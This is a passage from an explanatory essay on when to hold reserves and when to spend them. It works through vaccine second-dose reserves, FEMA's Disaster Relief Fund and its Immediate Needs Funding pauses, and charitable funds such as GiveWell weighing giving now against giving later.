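The marginal value of the stored dose is the loss to Ana, D·s, which depends on the expected delay and is zero if deliveries are certain to arrive on time. Suppose the delivery has a 10% chance of being four weeks late, so D averages 0.4, and let f be 0.52 and s 0.43. The stored dose is then worth 0.17 weeks of protection to Ana, and using it in week 1 is worth 3.06 weeks to Ben.

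If the first dose gives more protection than the second adds, the clinic should use both doses now, however late the delivery is. If it gives less, holding back a dose is better when the delay is long enough. With f at 0.3 and s at 0.65, the average delay would have to exceed eight weeks for holding back to be better.

The case for a reserve is stronger if protection from the first dose wears off. If protection drops from 52% to nothing when the second dose has not followed within six weeks, the reserve is better when the delivery is more than about six weeks late. But if the delivery will be either on time or 12 weeks late, holding the dose is justified only if the chance of a delay is at least about one in three. Tuite and colleagues also tried the six-week assumption, and the flexible plan still did better overall.

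### Infections that spread

A vaccinated person who avoids infection also avoids infecting others, so the benefit of an early dose can compound. Suppose each infected person infects 1.2 others a week later, and only infections up to week 8 count. The table shows how many infections one week of full protection prevents, with the direct effect in week 1 set to 1.

| Week of protection | Infections prevented in the vaccinated person | Total, including infections passed on by week 8 |
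|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 12.9 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

If we count only the benefit to the vaccinated person, a week of protection is worth more later, because infections are rising and the person is more likely to be exposed. Earlier protection is worth more if we also count the infections that person would pass on.

This matters most when the clinic's second delivery never comes. Using both doses in week 1 gives Ben some protection for all eight weeks but leaves Ana without her second dose from week 4 on. The clinic should still use both doses in week 1 if one dose gives at least 44% of full protection. That threshold counts only direct infections, and it falls to 33% if onward infections count too.

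Tuite and colleagues left onward infections out of their model, so they probably understated the advantage of using doses early. How much this mattered was uncertain at the time, because the main trials had measured illness rather than transmission.

### Unsteady deliveries

Real deliveries varied from week to week, so a smaller reserve could still be useful. Shumsky, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Allocating COVID-19 Vaccines*, simulated vaccinating 1,000 people with an average of 100 doses a week and four weeks between doses. In the simulation, clinics give overdue second doses first, set aside enough for the second doses due over a chosen number of weeks, and use the rest as first doses. The original American policy, which the paper calls a lockbox, was to set aside all four weeks' worth.

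The aim is to minimise the average time until people have had both doses, plus a penalty for late second doses. The table gives the best reserve when each week a second dose is late counts as one extra week.

| Standard deviation of weekly deliveries | Best reserve, in weeks of second doses | Shortfall from the hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 2.4% |
| 75 | 1.5 | 3.9% |

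The lockbox was too cautious even when a week of delay counted three times as much. But with the most erratic deliveries, about 45% of people got their second dose late without a reserve, and 5% waited at least four extra weeks. Under those conditions, keeping some reserve was best even with no penalty for lateness. Someone who gets a first dose just before a gap in supply will not finish any sooner, because the second dose will be late, but a stored dose can complete someone else's course during the gap.

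Second doses were delayed because clinics did not know how large future deliveries would be, not because deliveries were uneven. Had they known, clinics could have postponed some first doses by a week or two and given every second dose on time. Growing supply also reduced the best number of doses to hold back, since larger deliveries later could cover the second doses.

Deliveries to the New Hampshire hospital that prompted the study had a standard deviation almost as large as their average. For Massachusetts as a whole, the standard deviation was between a third and a half of the average. Based on these figures, the hospital had reason to hold at least a week and a half of second doses, but the state needed to hold only about half a week's worth.

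Ben Chaouch, Lo and Wong (2022), in *Should we allocate more COVID-19 vaccine doses to non-vaccinated individuals?*, added random supply shocks to a simulation of the US epidemic. In the simulation, using half of the available doses as first doses saved 33% more lives on average than guaranteeing every second dose. Part of this gain may come from spoilage, because the model assumes that 1% of unused doses are lost each day, according to MIT Sloan. At that rate, 19% of a stock held for three weeks would be lost.

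### Britain's longer interval

Tuite and colleagues wanted second doses given on time, but Britain chose to delay them, so its decision depended on how well a single dose worked. *Comparison between 1 and 2 dose prioritisation* (2021), a modelling paper for the British decision, put the efficacy of Pfizer's vaccine at 89% after one dose and 95% after two, and AstraZeneca's at 75% and 88%. At those rates, 100 Pfizer doses would give the equivalent of full protection to 89 people if 100 people got one dose each, but to only 47.5 if 50 people got two each.

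The published Pfizer trial had reported 52.4% efficacy for the first dose, which would make the comparison 52.4 to 47.5. Public Health England's *PHE report to JCVI on estimated efficacy of single vaccine dose* (2021) gave about 90% because it left out illness in the first two weeks, before the vaccine could have taken effect. The estimate covered only the following two weeks, since most participants then had their second dose.

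*Comparison between one and two dose SARS-CoV-2 vaccine prioritization* is a later version of the British model. In it, giving people two doses is better if the first provides less than half of full protection. Above half, the better choice also depends on who is next in line. With about 2 million doses, the best plan was to give care-home residents both doses even if the first provided as much as 70% of full protection. Their risk of dying was so high that the modest extra protection from a second dose could save more lives than a first dose for someone at lower risk.

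Shumsky and colleagues found that second doses should take priority over first doses, but they assumed that delaying one person's second dose by a week does at least as much harm as depriving someone else of a week of first-dose protection. The high British estimates of first-dose protection make that assumption hard to satisfy.

How long protection from the first dose lasts also matters. Physician's Weekly summarises a model by David Paltiel and colleagues in which a single dose with 55% efficacy prevented as many infections as two doses with 95% efficacy if protection was lifelong. When the duration of protection was uncertain, the single dose needed 75% efficacy to match two doses.

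Later evidence favoured delaying the second dose, most clearly for AstraZeneca's vaccine. An analysis of four trials with 17,178 adults, reported by CIDRAP's *Delaying 2nd AstraZeneca COVID shot may boost efficacy*, found that one dose gave 76% protection for three months. Two doses were 81.3% effective when given at least 12 weeks apart and 55.1% effective when given less than six weeks apart, according to the medical news site the limbic. The analysis was exploratory and the researchers planned it after the trials, so people with long and short gaps may have differed in other ways. If the longer gap caused the difference, Britain's delay increased the protection from two doses as well as freeing doses for other people. By May 2021, more countries were doubling or tripling the interval, and studies had supported the strategy, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Delayed Second Dose Turns Into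 a Win for Vaccine-Starved Places* (2021).

The best delay for the second dose also depended on supply. *Evaluation of COVID-19 vaccination strategies with a delayed second dose* found that, if first-dose protection did not wane, a delay of 12 to 15 weeks was best at preventing severe illness when 30 doses per 10,000 people were given each day. At higher vaccination rates the best delay was shorter, because more doses were available for people who had not yet had one.

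### The case for the reserve

Nobody had these results in December 2020. The BMJ's *Covid-19 vaccination* reports that Pfizer said it had no evidence that protection lasted beyond 21 days, and that the 89% estimate had a confidence interval from 52% to 97%. The heads of the US Food and Drug Administration and of its vaccines division called changes to the dosing schedule "premature and not rooted solidly in the available evidence". The lack of evidence was a stronger argument against the British policy than against the flexible American one, which kept the tested interval unless supply failed.

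A reserve also does little harm when something other than supply limits vaccination, because storing a dose delays nobody if the clinic could not have used it before the next delivery. By the end of 2020, clinics in the United States had given only about 3 million doses, and by mid-January states had ordered only about 75% of the doses available to them. Thomas Bollyky of the Council on Foreign Relations, in an editorial published with Tuite's paper, doubted that stretching doses would help much until supply became the main constraint.

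Postponing promised second doses could also reduce trust. The British Medical Association called the rescheduling of booked second doses "totally unfair", and *What to know about delaying second COVID vaccine shots* (Lauerman and Gale, 2021) reported scientists' warnings that untested schedules could undermine confidence in the vaccines. In the clinic example, if the delivery is two weeks late, using both doses at once still gains about three weeks of protection for each pair of patients. Someone who refuses vaccination because of the delay loses about 19 weeks of protection over a 20-week wave. Holding back second doses would therefore be better if at least one person refused for roughly every 12 whose second dose was late.

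The announcement about the reserve caused the loss of trust in the United States. Oregon had planned to start vaccinating older people on 23 January because Azar had promised more doses. Its health director wrote to him that the missing doses put those plans "at grave risk". Second doses were not expected to be affected, because the government was still taking them from new production.

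## The US Disaster Relief Fund

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the US Disaster Relief Fund, which pays for aid to states, towns and households after the president declares a disaster. Unlike vaccine deliveries, which followed a manufacturer's schedule, new money reaches the fund only when Congress votes for it. The money does not expire at the end of the fiscal year, which runs from October to September, so FEMA can save what it does not need.

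### The cutoff rule

For most of the year, FEMA follows something close to a spend-as-you-go policy, committing money to each eligible project once reviewers approve it. When the balance runs low, it switches to Immediate Needs Funding, described in its *Immediate Needs Funding Fact Sheet* (2024). It then keeps paying for emergency response, aid to survivors, firefighting grants and its field staff. It stops making new commitments to permanent rebuilding, reimbursing towns for finished work and projects that would reduce future damage, unless lives depend on them. FEMA still processes applications for the paused work so that it can pay once the fund is replenished.

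FEMA's chief financial officer orders the switch when expected needs threaten to exceed the money left, not at a fixed balance. The balance must also cover the first response to a new catastrophe. In practice, the trigger has been around $3 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Disaster Relief Fund State of Play* (2026) lists the balance as just under $2.8 billion when FEMA made the switch in August 2017 and $3.4 billion in August 2023. Hurricane Ian cost FEMA about $2.6 billion in its first 30 days in 2022. At that rate, $3 billion would cover about five weeks of one such storm.

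FEMA should start postponing rebuilding projects when the fund's balance falls to a certain quantile of the emergency needs that could arise before the next refill. An airline sets its reserve of seats in a similar way, except that it turns customers away instead of postponing them. Suppose delaying a dollar of rebuilding until the refill does 2 cents of harm, and lacking a dollar in an emergency does a dollar of harm. FEMA should then keep enough that emergency needs have a 2% chance of exceeding the balance before the refill.

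### Four years of pauses

FEMA ordered the 2023 pause on 29 August, during a major fire and several hurricanes. It had intended to give ten days' notice but gave none (FEMA, 2023). The pause lasted 34 days, until new money from Congress became available, and pushed about $8 billion of rebuilding and mitigation work into the next fiscal year.

Rebuilding work deferred in 2023 helped cause the next pause. In March 2024 FEMA projected that the fund would run out of money in August and end the year almost $7.4 billion short, less than the cost of the work carried over from 2023. FEMA paused rebuilding money again on 7 August for 55 days and deferred about $9.5 billion. On 1 October the fund had $22.25 billion available for major disasters. Paying for the delayed projects and for Hurricanes Helene and Milton reduced this to $3.6 billion in two months.

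In March 2025, FEMA projected that the fund would run out by June, but it announced no pause and the fund ended the fiscal year with $8.4 billion. FEMA had moved more than $10 billion of commitments into 2026, mostly for pandemic aid, and had recovered $8.2 billion from older projects, about $3 billion more than it expected. It also reported "review delays" in 16 of 31 other large disasters. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, described the agency as operating as if under Immediate Needs Funding without telling the states. An unannounced pause saves as much money as an announced one, but states cannot plan for it.

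Funding for the Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, lapsed in February 2026. On 22 February the department announced restrictions on disaster spending, although the fund's latest published balance was $9.3 billion, about three times the usual trigger for restrictions. The balance had dropped to about $3 billion by late April, according to News4JAX's *FEMA funding restored after shutdown ends as wildfires burn in Georgia* (2026). Bloomberg Government reported in *FEMA Starts Triaging Disaster Relief as Shutdown Drains Funds* (2026) that FEMA announced Immediate Needs Funding on 29 April. Congress ended the 75-day lapse the next day with a bill that, according to the news site NOTUS, put more than $20 billion into the fund.

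### What the delay costs

In the White House's *On-the-Record Remarks by Office of Management and Budget Director Shalanda Young* (2024), Deanne Criswell, then FEMA's head, said the 2024 pause had delayed more than 3,000 projects worth $8.8 billion, a little less than the Congressional Research Service's figure. The delayed funding included $8.7 million for a temporary high school in Wynne, Arkansas, where a tornado had destroyed the old one the year before. The pause covered the start of the school year. Another $58 million was for communications equipment in the US Virgin Islands that Hurricane Maria had damaged seven years earlier.

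Criswell said the delays caused cash-flow problems, especially for smaller and rural communities. Many of the paused payments reimburse communities for work they have already paid for, so a town with small savings may have to borrow or put off other spending while it waits. Mattson and Freel, in *FEMA lifts Immediate Needs Funding restrictions*, write that the counties' association reported a similar strain. The $8.8 billion is the amount that was delayed, and the harm from the delay must be much smaller. Rebuilding often takes three years or more, so an eight-week pause adds little to most projects. The exceptions are projects that cannot start without the money and towns that cannot borrow.

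### A few disasters take most of the money

Spending from the fund varies greatly from year to year. The Congressional Budget Office found that it averaged about $12 billion a year from 1992 to 2021, in 2022 dollars, but ranged from $2 billion in 1992 to $47 billion in 2020. Presidents declared more than 1,700 major disasters in that time, but eight events accounted for about half of the spending.

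| Event | Share of spending, 1992 to 2021 |
|---|---|
| Covid-19 pandemic | 20% |
| Hurricanes Katrina, Rita and Wilma (2005) | 18% |
| Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria (2017) | 9% |
| Hurricane Sandy (2012) | 5% |

This concentration suggests a fat tail but does not show how fat it is. USAFacts' *How much does FEMA spend on disaster response in the US?* lists the four costliest disasters since 1998, in 2026 dollars: the pandemic at $102.5 billion, Maria at $60 billion, Katrina at $25.9 billion and Sandy at $20.6 billion. If the largest disasters follow a power law, these four give a rough estimate of the tail exponent. The first three cost 5.0, 2.9 and 1.3 times as much as Sandy. The average natural logarithm of these ratios is 0.97, and its reciprocal, about 1.0, is the estimated exponent. Leaving out the pandemic, an unusual use of the fund, raises the estimate to 1.5. With so few events,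 the estimate is very uncertain, and the 95% interval with the pandemic included runs from 0.2 to 2.5.

FEMA also has trouble estimating the cost of a catastrophe after it has begun. It first expected to commit $17.6 billion to the COVID-19 pandemic, but its estimate rose to $63.8 billion after six months, $122 billion after a year and $171.6 billion by March 2024. These figures come from *FEMA's COVID-19 Assistance* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

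### The mean excess

A quantile gives the chance that needs will exceed a reserve, but not by how much. The mean excess is the average overshoot in the cases where needs do exceed it. For a need X and a reserve R, it is

e(R) = E[X − R | X > R].

As with the house seller's offers, exponential needs with an average of 1 have a mean excess of 1 however large the reserve. Pareto needs that exceed R follow another Pareto distribution with the same exponent α and a minimum of R, so they average Rα/(α − 1) and the mean excess is

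e(R) = R/(α − 1).

With an exponent of 2 and a reserve of 5, needs that exceed the reserve do so by 5 on average.

| Reserve | Exponential: chance of exceeding it | Average overshoot | Pareto, exponent 2: chance of exceeding it | Average overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 7 | 1 | 1 in 16 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 in 148 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 | 1 in 400 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 in 485 million | 1 | 1 in 1,600 | 20 |

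A larger reserve helps against a fat tail because needs exceed it less often, but it helps slowly. The average unfunded need is the chance that needs exceed the reserve times the average overshoot when they do. Doubling the reserve from 5 to 10 cuts the average unfunded need by more than 99% in the exponential case and by half in the Pareto case. Enlarging the reserve helps even less when the tail is fatter. At an exponent of 1.5 the average overshoot is twice the reserve, and at 1 or below it is infinite.

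A reserve is therefore an expensive way to prepare for rare catastrophes, because the money sits idle in nearly every year. Suppose that the figures in the table are a year's needs, and that a fund with a reserve of 5 wants protection up to 50. Needs between those limits average 0.045 a year, so an insurer charging twice the expected cost would charge 0.09 a year. If idle money costs the fund 2% a year, holding another 45 in reserve would cost 0.90, ten times as much. The insurer must be able to pay 45 when the catastrophe comes, and a government's cheapest source of such a sum is usually its own borrowing. An emergency appropriation works like insurance that taxpayers pay for after the event.

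Nearly three quarters of the money Congress gave the Disaster Relief Fund between 1992 and 2021 came in supplemental appropriations, which are made outside the regular annual budget. The annual request covers planned spending on past catastrophes and the expected cost of disasters under $500 million each, estimated from a ten-year average. For new catastrophes, it includes only a $2 billion reserve for the first response.

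Because Congress acts as the insurer, the reserve has to last only until Congress provides more money. Most of a catastrophe's cost comes later, since emergency work usually ends within six months while rebuilding takes years. At Hurricane Ian's early spending rate of about $86 million a day, $2 billion would last 23 days. Congress passed a $7.4 billion supplement 11 days after FEMA paused rebuilding in August 2017. The 2026 funding lapse lasted 75 days, and a storm like Ian at its start could have used about $6.5 billion if spending had continued at Ian's early rate. The size of the reserve should therefore depend on both the weather and how long Congress might take to act.

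### If Congress always refills the fund

FEMA has less reason to save money if Congress is likely to refill an empty fund in time. In the earlier example, delaying a dollar of rebuilding does 2 cents of harm, and being a dollar short in an emergency does a dollar of harm. If there is a 10% chance that emergency needs will exceed the balance, a saved dollar prevents 10 cents of harm on average, so FEMA should save it. But if Congress refills an empty fund in time nine times out of ten, the saved dollar prevents only 1 cent of harm on average, and FEMA should spend it on rebuilding.

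FEMA's choice is sensible if it has judged Congress correctly. The risk is that Congress also relies on FEMA. Lawmakers know that FEMA will protect emergency work by pausing everything else, so they can delay a vote without leaving survivors unaided. Money for a future disaster also competes with present uses, while money for a recent one is popular. If each side relies on the other, towns wait longer for rebuilding money.

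The budget rules give FEMA little incentive to save. Painter (2024), in *The Disaster Relief Fund*, notes that the annual request subtracts the balance FEMA expects to carry over, so a dollar saved this year lowers next year's request by a dollar. Congress also cancelled almost $2.5 billion of unspent money between 2014 and 2017 and used it to offset other spending in the Department of Homeland Security's budget. That money came from the part of the fund that does not pay for major disasters, so the cancellations are only indirect evidence about the main balance.

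The clearest sign that FEMA counts on a refill is its spending around the 2026 lapse. On 23 April, six days before it announced Immediate Needs Funding, the agency approved more than $657 million in pandemic reimbursements. FEMA (2026) explained that it had continued to provide funding while "forecasting that the agency would be funded". Two months earlier, officials had told Everett (2026), in *FEMA disaster relief fund nearly empty, officials say*, that a new round of payments would bring the balance just below $5 billion. Politics may explain those payments better than carelessness, since an agency that wants Congress to act has a reason to let its balance fall. E&E News' *FEMA allots $5B in disaster aid* quotes Senator Patty Murray, who called the timing a "transparent political ploy" because the department had held the money back for months and released it during the shutdown.

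Other evidence suggests that FEMA does not take a refill for granted. In September 2011 the fund came within days of running out and was expected to fall below one day's operating expenses. FEMA then changed how it committed money so that balances would last longer, and it did not need Immediate Needs Funding again until 2017. But around the same time, Congress began to provide more money in the annual budget by letting major-disaster funding exceed its spending limits, so it is unclear how much FEMA's own restraint helped.

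Refills are also less dependable than the argument assumes. GAO's *Disaster Relief Fund* (1993) attributes the 1991 shortfall partly to a late supplement in a year with no regular appropriation. President Biden asked for another $9 billion in October 2023, and Congress did not provide it before the 2024 pause. In November 2024 the administration asked for $40 billion and received $29 billion. This record gives the agency good reason to keep a reserve, and the pauses are a form of saving.

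Disaster costs have a fat tail, which is a good reason to pay for catastrophes afterwards, so the heavy use of supplements does not show that lawmakers neglect the fund. The 2024 shortfall is better evidence of neglect, because FEMA forecast it about five months ahead and it came largely from costs that were already known. The administration also contributed to the underfunding. The Congressional Research Service's *The Disaster Relief Fund* (2025) reports that FEMA calculated a need of almost $29 billion for 2025, but the administration requested $23.7 billion to stay within a budget limit. Congress frequently gives the fund more than the administration requests.

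One remedy is for Congress to agree in advance to refill the fund. In 1993 Congress gave the fund $1.7 billion and made another $265 million available as soon as the president formally requested it. Congress stopped including such money in annual appropriations after 2002. A larger standby amount would shorten the wait for new money, and so reduce the reserve FEMA needs, without leaving large sums idle.

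Another proposal is to raise the threshold for declaring a disaster, so that fewer events would qualify for the fund. The administration's FEMA Review Council proposed this in May 2026, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Government Watchdog Dings FEMA for Staff Reductions and Lack of Planning*. With a higher threshold, states would have more reason to prepare for small disasters. The change would do little to reduce the shortfalls, because disasters costing more than $500 million each made up 89% of FEMA's estimated needs for 2025, and these would still qualify.

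### Early and late claimants

Different spending rules can divide the same total very differently among claimants. Under a spend-as-you-go policy, a town hit early in the year gets all its money, but the fund may be empty when another is hit late in the year. Immediate Needs Funding protects the latest victims by holding back money from people still recovering from older disasters.

*Sequential Fair Allocation and Routing in Nonprofit Operations* (Gao, Iravani and Sinclair, 2026) studies a truck that carries a fixed amount of food to several sites, where each site's need becomes known only when the truck arrives. The paper measures fairness by the fill rate, the share of a site's need that the truck meets. Under the best policy, the truck meets a need in full if it is below a threshold and only in part if it is above. Above the threshold, the policy balances the fill rate at the current site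 against the lowest fill rate expected at later ones.

Suppose a truck carries 12 units to two sites, and the second will need either 4 or 8 with equal chance. If the first site needs 4 or less, the truck can meet its need in full, because at least 8 units remain for the second. If the first site needs 8, first come, first served would give it all 8 and leave 4, so the second site would get all or half of what it needs, an average of 75%. Giving the first site 6.67 units instead meets 83% of its need. The second site then gets 100% or 67% of what it needs, which also averages 83%.

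Under this approach, the fund would pay part of every large claim throughout the year, instead of paying in full until August and then paying nothing for rebuilding. There are two reasons not to copy it exactly. A fill rate treats every unit of need alike, but a dollar for shelter after a storm matters more than a dollar for next year's road repairs. Also, the truck never gets new supplies, whereas the fund usually gets money around 1 October, so claims delayed late in the year have a shorter wait. If FEMA had spread the $9.5 billion of delays in 2024 evenly over the year, the money would have waited an average of six months, instead of the roughly four weeks it waited because FEMA paused payments near the end.

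Pausing late keeps total waiting short but concentrates it on places whose approvals come in August and September. When FEMA ended the 2023 pause, it promised to process more than 2,400 delayed projects in the order it had paused them (FEMA, 2023). Those projects drew on the 2024 budget, and by August 2024 another group of towns was waiting.

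## Charitable funds: give now or later

Unlike FEMA, a private charitable fund can invest what it doesn't spend, so its money can grow. It also has no fixed end date, since nobody knows when people will stop needing help. Each year it must decide how much of its money to give away.

### What a year's wait does to a dollar

Suppose a fund can do one unit of good with a dollar today. If it invests the dollar at a return r, it has 1 + r dollars a year later. With probability h it will have lost the money by then, or its managers will have turned to other purposes, so an average of (1 + r)(1 − h) dollars remains for the original aim. Over the same year the cost of a unit of good rises by a fraction g, perhaps because other donors have paid for the cheapest projects. Holding the dollar for a year therefore multiplies the good it does by

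(1 + r)(1 − h)/(1 + g).

The fund should wait if this factor is above 1 and spend if it is below 1. With a return of 5%, a 1% chance of loss and a 3% rise in cost, the factor is 1.009, so waiting a year gains about 0.9%. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Return | Chance of loss | Rise in cost | Factor for one year | Factor for 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 3% | 1.009 | 1.58 |
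| 4% | 1% | 3% | 0.9996 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 2% | 3% | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 1% | 4% | 0.9995 | 0.98 |
| 7% | 1% | 3% | 1.028 | 4.07 |

An error of one percentage point in the wrong direction in the estimate of returns, losses or costs reverses the choice between giving now and giving later. Nobody can forecast these that closely over decades, so two careful trustees can use the same formula and disagree.

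The chance of loss acts as a discount rate. A fund may care equally about people alive now and people alive in 50 years. But if it has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has only a 61% chance of surviving to help the later group, so it should count their benefits at 61% of their full value. This is equivalent to an annual discount rate of 1.01%.

A fund's managers should discount the distant future less if they are unsure of its yearly risk of failure. If that risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%, it averages 1%, but the fund's chance of lasting 50 years is 68%, compared with 61% if the risk were known to be 1%. A fund that has survived for decades is more likely to be one of the safe ones.

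### A charity that publishes its cutoff

GiveWell, an American nonprofit, looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar and directs donors' money to them. It publishes its cutoff, which it calls its bar, as a multiple of the good done by giving cash to very poor people, so a programme at 8x does eight times as much good per dollar as cash. Until November 2025 the unit was GiveWell's estimate for cash transfers by the charity GiveDirectly. According to GiveWell (2026), the new unit has a similar value but does not depend on that charity. GiveWell warns that its estimates are extremely rough.

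GiveWell's *We aim to cost-effectively direct around $1 billion annually by 2025* (2021) explains that GiveWell might raise $560 million that year but expected to find only $400 million of grants that met its bar of 8x, or eight times as cost-effective as cash transfers. GiveWell could give the other $160 million to GiveDirectly for cash transfers (1x), lower the bar, or keep the money for later. It planned to spend about $50 million on grants between 5x and 8x and to hold about $110 million, which it expected to spend at 5x or better within a few years. It estimated that the money it held would do as much good as $550 million in immediate cash transfers.

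Comparing later grants with giving cash now leaves a lot of room for error. GiveWell (2021) calculated that even if grants became 10% less effective each year, one at 5x would take more than 15 years to fall to 1x, the value of cash. Comparing later grants with current ones just below the 5x cutoff was harder. If waiting a year reduced a grant's value by 10%, a 5x grant next year would be worth only 4.5x now, so GiveWell should have been willing to fund anything above 4.5x immediately. Investment returns did not help GiveWell directly, because its largest donor, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), kept the money and the returns until GiveWell needed it.

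GiveDirectly called the decision "odd timing" in a pandemic that had pushed 150 million people into extreme poverty. According to Devex's *GiveWell's move to delay $110M reopens debate on giving now vs. later*, GiveDirectly thought GiveWell was overestimating how much better it would use the money later and overlooking the views of people in poverty.

GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* later estimated that GiveDirectly's main programme was three to four times as cost-effective as GiveWell had thought. A grant that starts at 5x and loses 10% a year would therefore stay ahead of GiveDirectly for two to five years instead of 15.

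Waiting nevertheless turned out to be the better choice. By July 2022 GiveWell expected to find about $750 million of grants at 6x or better but to raise only $500 to $600 million. Financial markets had fallen, and Open Philanthropy had cut its planned gift from $500 million to $350 million. GiveWell raised its bar from about 6x to 10x, so a dollar saved from a 5x grant in 2021 could now do twice as much good. But because of errors in its projections, GiveWell had saved much less than the $110 million it planned.

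The previous year's forecast of $740 million in grants had been almost exactly right, but its forecast of $870 million in funds raised had been far too high. In reply to a reader, a GiveWell staff member said this unpredictability was a reason to set a higher and firmer bar and let savings absorb the difference between good and bad years. GiveWell had usually moved the bar instead, so that spending roughly matched donations.

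GiveWell has kept changing its bar since then. In April 2023, GiveWell (2023) expected gifts from Open Philanthropy to taper. Later that year, in *Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations*, Berger and Oehlsen announced $300 million over three years, which returned the annual amount to its 2020 level. In November 2025, GiveWell set the bar at 8x. It raised $616 million and directed $427 million in 2025 (GiveWell, 2026). Coefficient Giving's December commitment of $175 million for 2026 may account for much of the difference.

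By May 2026, GiveWell had lowered its bar to 6x. Its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) estimates that the latest cut allowed about $90 million of grants that GiveWell might not otherwise have made that year. GiveWell expected to grant about $1 billion or more in 2026, compared with $418 million in 2025.

Changes in the funding cutoff matter far more than a few points of investment return. A dollar invested at 5% from July 2022 to May 2026 would have grown to about $1.21. But the least effective grant that GiveWell would fund fell from 10x to 6x in that time, so the invested dollar would have done only about 72% as much good in 2026 as a dollar given in 2022. Whether a donor should wait therefore depends mainly on how much money others will give.

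### Why spread the spending

If a fund's yearly factor stayed above 1 however much it held, the fund should never spend anything. Diminishing returns within each year prevent this, because the best grants can absorb only so much money and the next best do less good per dollar.

Suppose that in each of two years the first $100 million of grants does 10 times as much good per dollar as cash transfers, the next $100 million 8 times, the next 6 times and the next 4 times. A fund that spends $400 million in the first year does as much good as $2.8 billion in cash transfers. If it spends $200 million each year, it does as much good as $3.6 billion, because each additional $100 million in the same year does less good. Reservoir operators spread a shortage over two years for the same reason. A fund whose money grows should spend until the last dollar it grants this year does as much good as the last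 dollar it grants next year, multiplied by the yearly growth factor.

Suppose other donors will spend $200 million in the second year on the 10x and 8x grants. The fund should then spend $300 million in the first year and $100 million in the second. This does as much good as $3.0 billion in cash, compared with $2.8 billion if the fund splits its money evenly. If the other donors never come, the same plan does $3.4 billion worth of good, compared with $3.6 billion for an even split. The possible gain and the possible loss are both $200 million, so the fund should spend the extra $100 million early if the donors are more likely than not to come.

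Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) argues that funders do the most good by smoothing their combined spending over time, and says that it now expects much more money later from its main partner, Good Ventures, and from others. It therefore halved its own bar for global health, to about 4.5x in GiveWell's units. As long as GiveWell's bar was higher, the same money would do more good if moved to GiveWell, so Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment from $175 million to $1 billion. At the end of November, it added $1.5 billion for GiveWell's main work in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over two years (Reid, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, 2026).

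The expected money may not come. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), the amount depends on the price of some very volatile assets, the share of them that owners give away, and the share of those gifts that goes to global health. Coefficient Giving thinks future funding is as likely to be much larger than it expects as it is to be low or zero. If funding could also fall between these extremes, the chance of substantial new money is above one half, and the example favours spending faster.

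A fund with no other donors to consider must also choose how much to spend each year. Suppose the good done in a year grows with the logarithm of spending, so that each doubling adds the same amount, and nothing counts after the fund fails. The best policy is then to spend a share h of the fund every year, where h is the yearly chance of failure, whatever the values of r and g. A fund with a 1% yearly chance of failing should spend 1% a year. A higher return makes each saved dollar grow more, but it also makes the fund richer later, so each extra dollar does less good. These two effects cancel.

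The result depends on how fast the benefit of extra spending diminishes. If good grows with the square root of spending, a curve that flattens out more slowly, the fund in the first row of the earlier table should spend only about 0.1% a year. With a 4% investment return, it should spend about 1% a year.

### The case for patience

Investments pay a return partly to compensate savers for waiting, because most people would rather have money sooner. A fund that cares equally about people now and later doesn't need that compensation, so it can gain by giving later. Suppose the incomes of the people it helps grow by 2% a year, and an extra dollar becomes worth 2% less to them each year as a result. If investments return 3.5%, waiting gains about 1.5% a year, before accounting for the risk of loss.

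In *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more*, an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), the Oxford economist Philip Trammell adds that a fund that waits can use what people learn in the meantime. He accepts that the fund may lose its money or its values may change, but argues that the benefits of waiting outweigh these risks.

Trammell's more original argument, in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), concerns several funders who pay for the same public good but differ in patience. Earlier models almost always assumed that everyone discounts the future at the same rate. Trammell shows that even a small difference changes the result. In the simplest cases, patient funders spend nothing early and impatient ones spend nothing late. An earlier version of the paper found that patient funders should invest all their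 money for long periods.

For example, suppose two funders support the same cause for two years, and the good done each year is the logarithm of their combined spending that year. The impatient funder has $8 million and values good done next year a third as much as good done this year. The patient funder has $4 million and values both years equally. If the impatient funder controlled all $12 million, it would spend $9 million this year and $3 million next year, while the patient funder would prefer to spend $6 million each year.

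If the patient funder spends $2 million each year, the impatient one can spend $7 million this year and $1 million next year. The totals are then $9 million and $3 million, the split the impatient funder wanted. The patient funder's early spending has only let the impatient one shift money between years. If the patient funder holds everything until next year, the impatient one spends all $8 million this year, and the totals are $8 million and $4 million.

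This helps the patient funder but does not give it control. The impatient funder gains from moving first, because it can spend everything on the early years and leave the patient funder to pay for the later ones, which the impatient funder also values a little. Good Ventures is in a similar position. It has long preferred to spend faster, and Coefficient Giving hopes that later donors will take over, though it has more money available now than they do.

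The argument depends on other funders noticing how much the patient funder spends and responding to it. If they would give the same amounts regardless, the patient funder's early spending does not displace theirs, and the benefit of waiting comes only from returns and learning.

### The case for spending now

Good giving opportunities can shrink quickly. In 2021 GiveWell expected its grants to become less effective as it funded the best opportunities, and a fall in the bar from 8x to 6x in one year equals a 33% rise in the cost of doing good. Economic growth has a similar effect, because a dollar does less good as the people receiving it become richer. Coefficient Giving gives a related, secondary reason for spending faster. It thinks advanced AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so much richer that global health would need far fewer donations.

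A fund that holds money for later may drift from its original purpose. If the chance of this is 1% a year, the fund has an even chance of keeping its purpose for 69 years. At 3% a year, that falls to 23 years. Once the money is given away, only its recipients can drift from that purpose.

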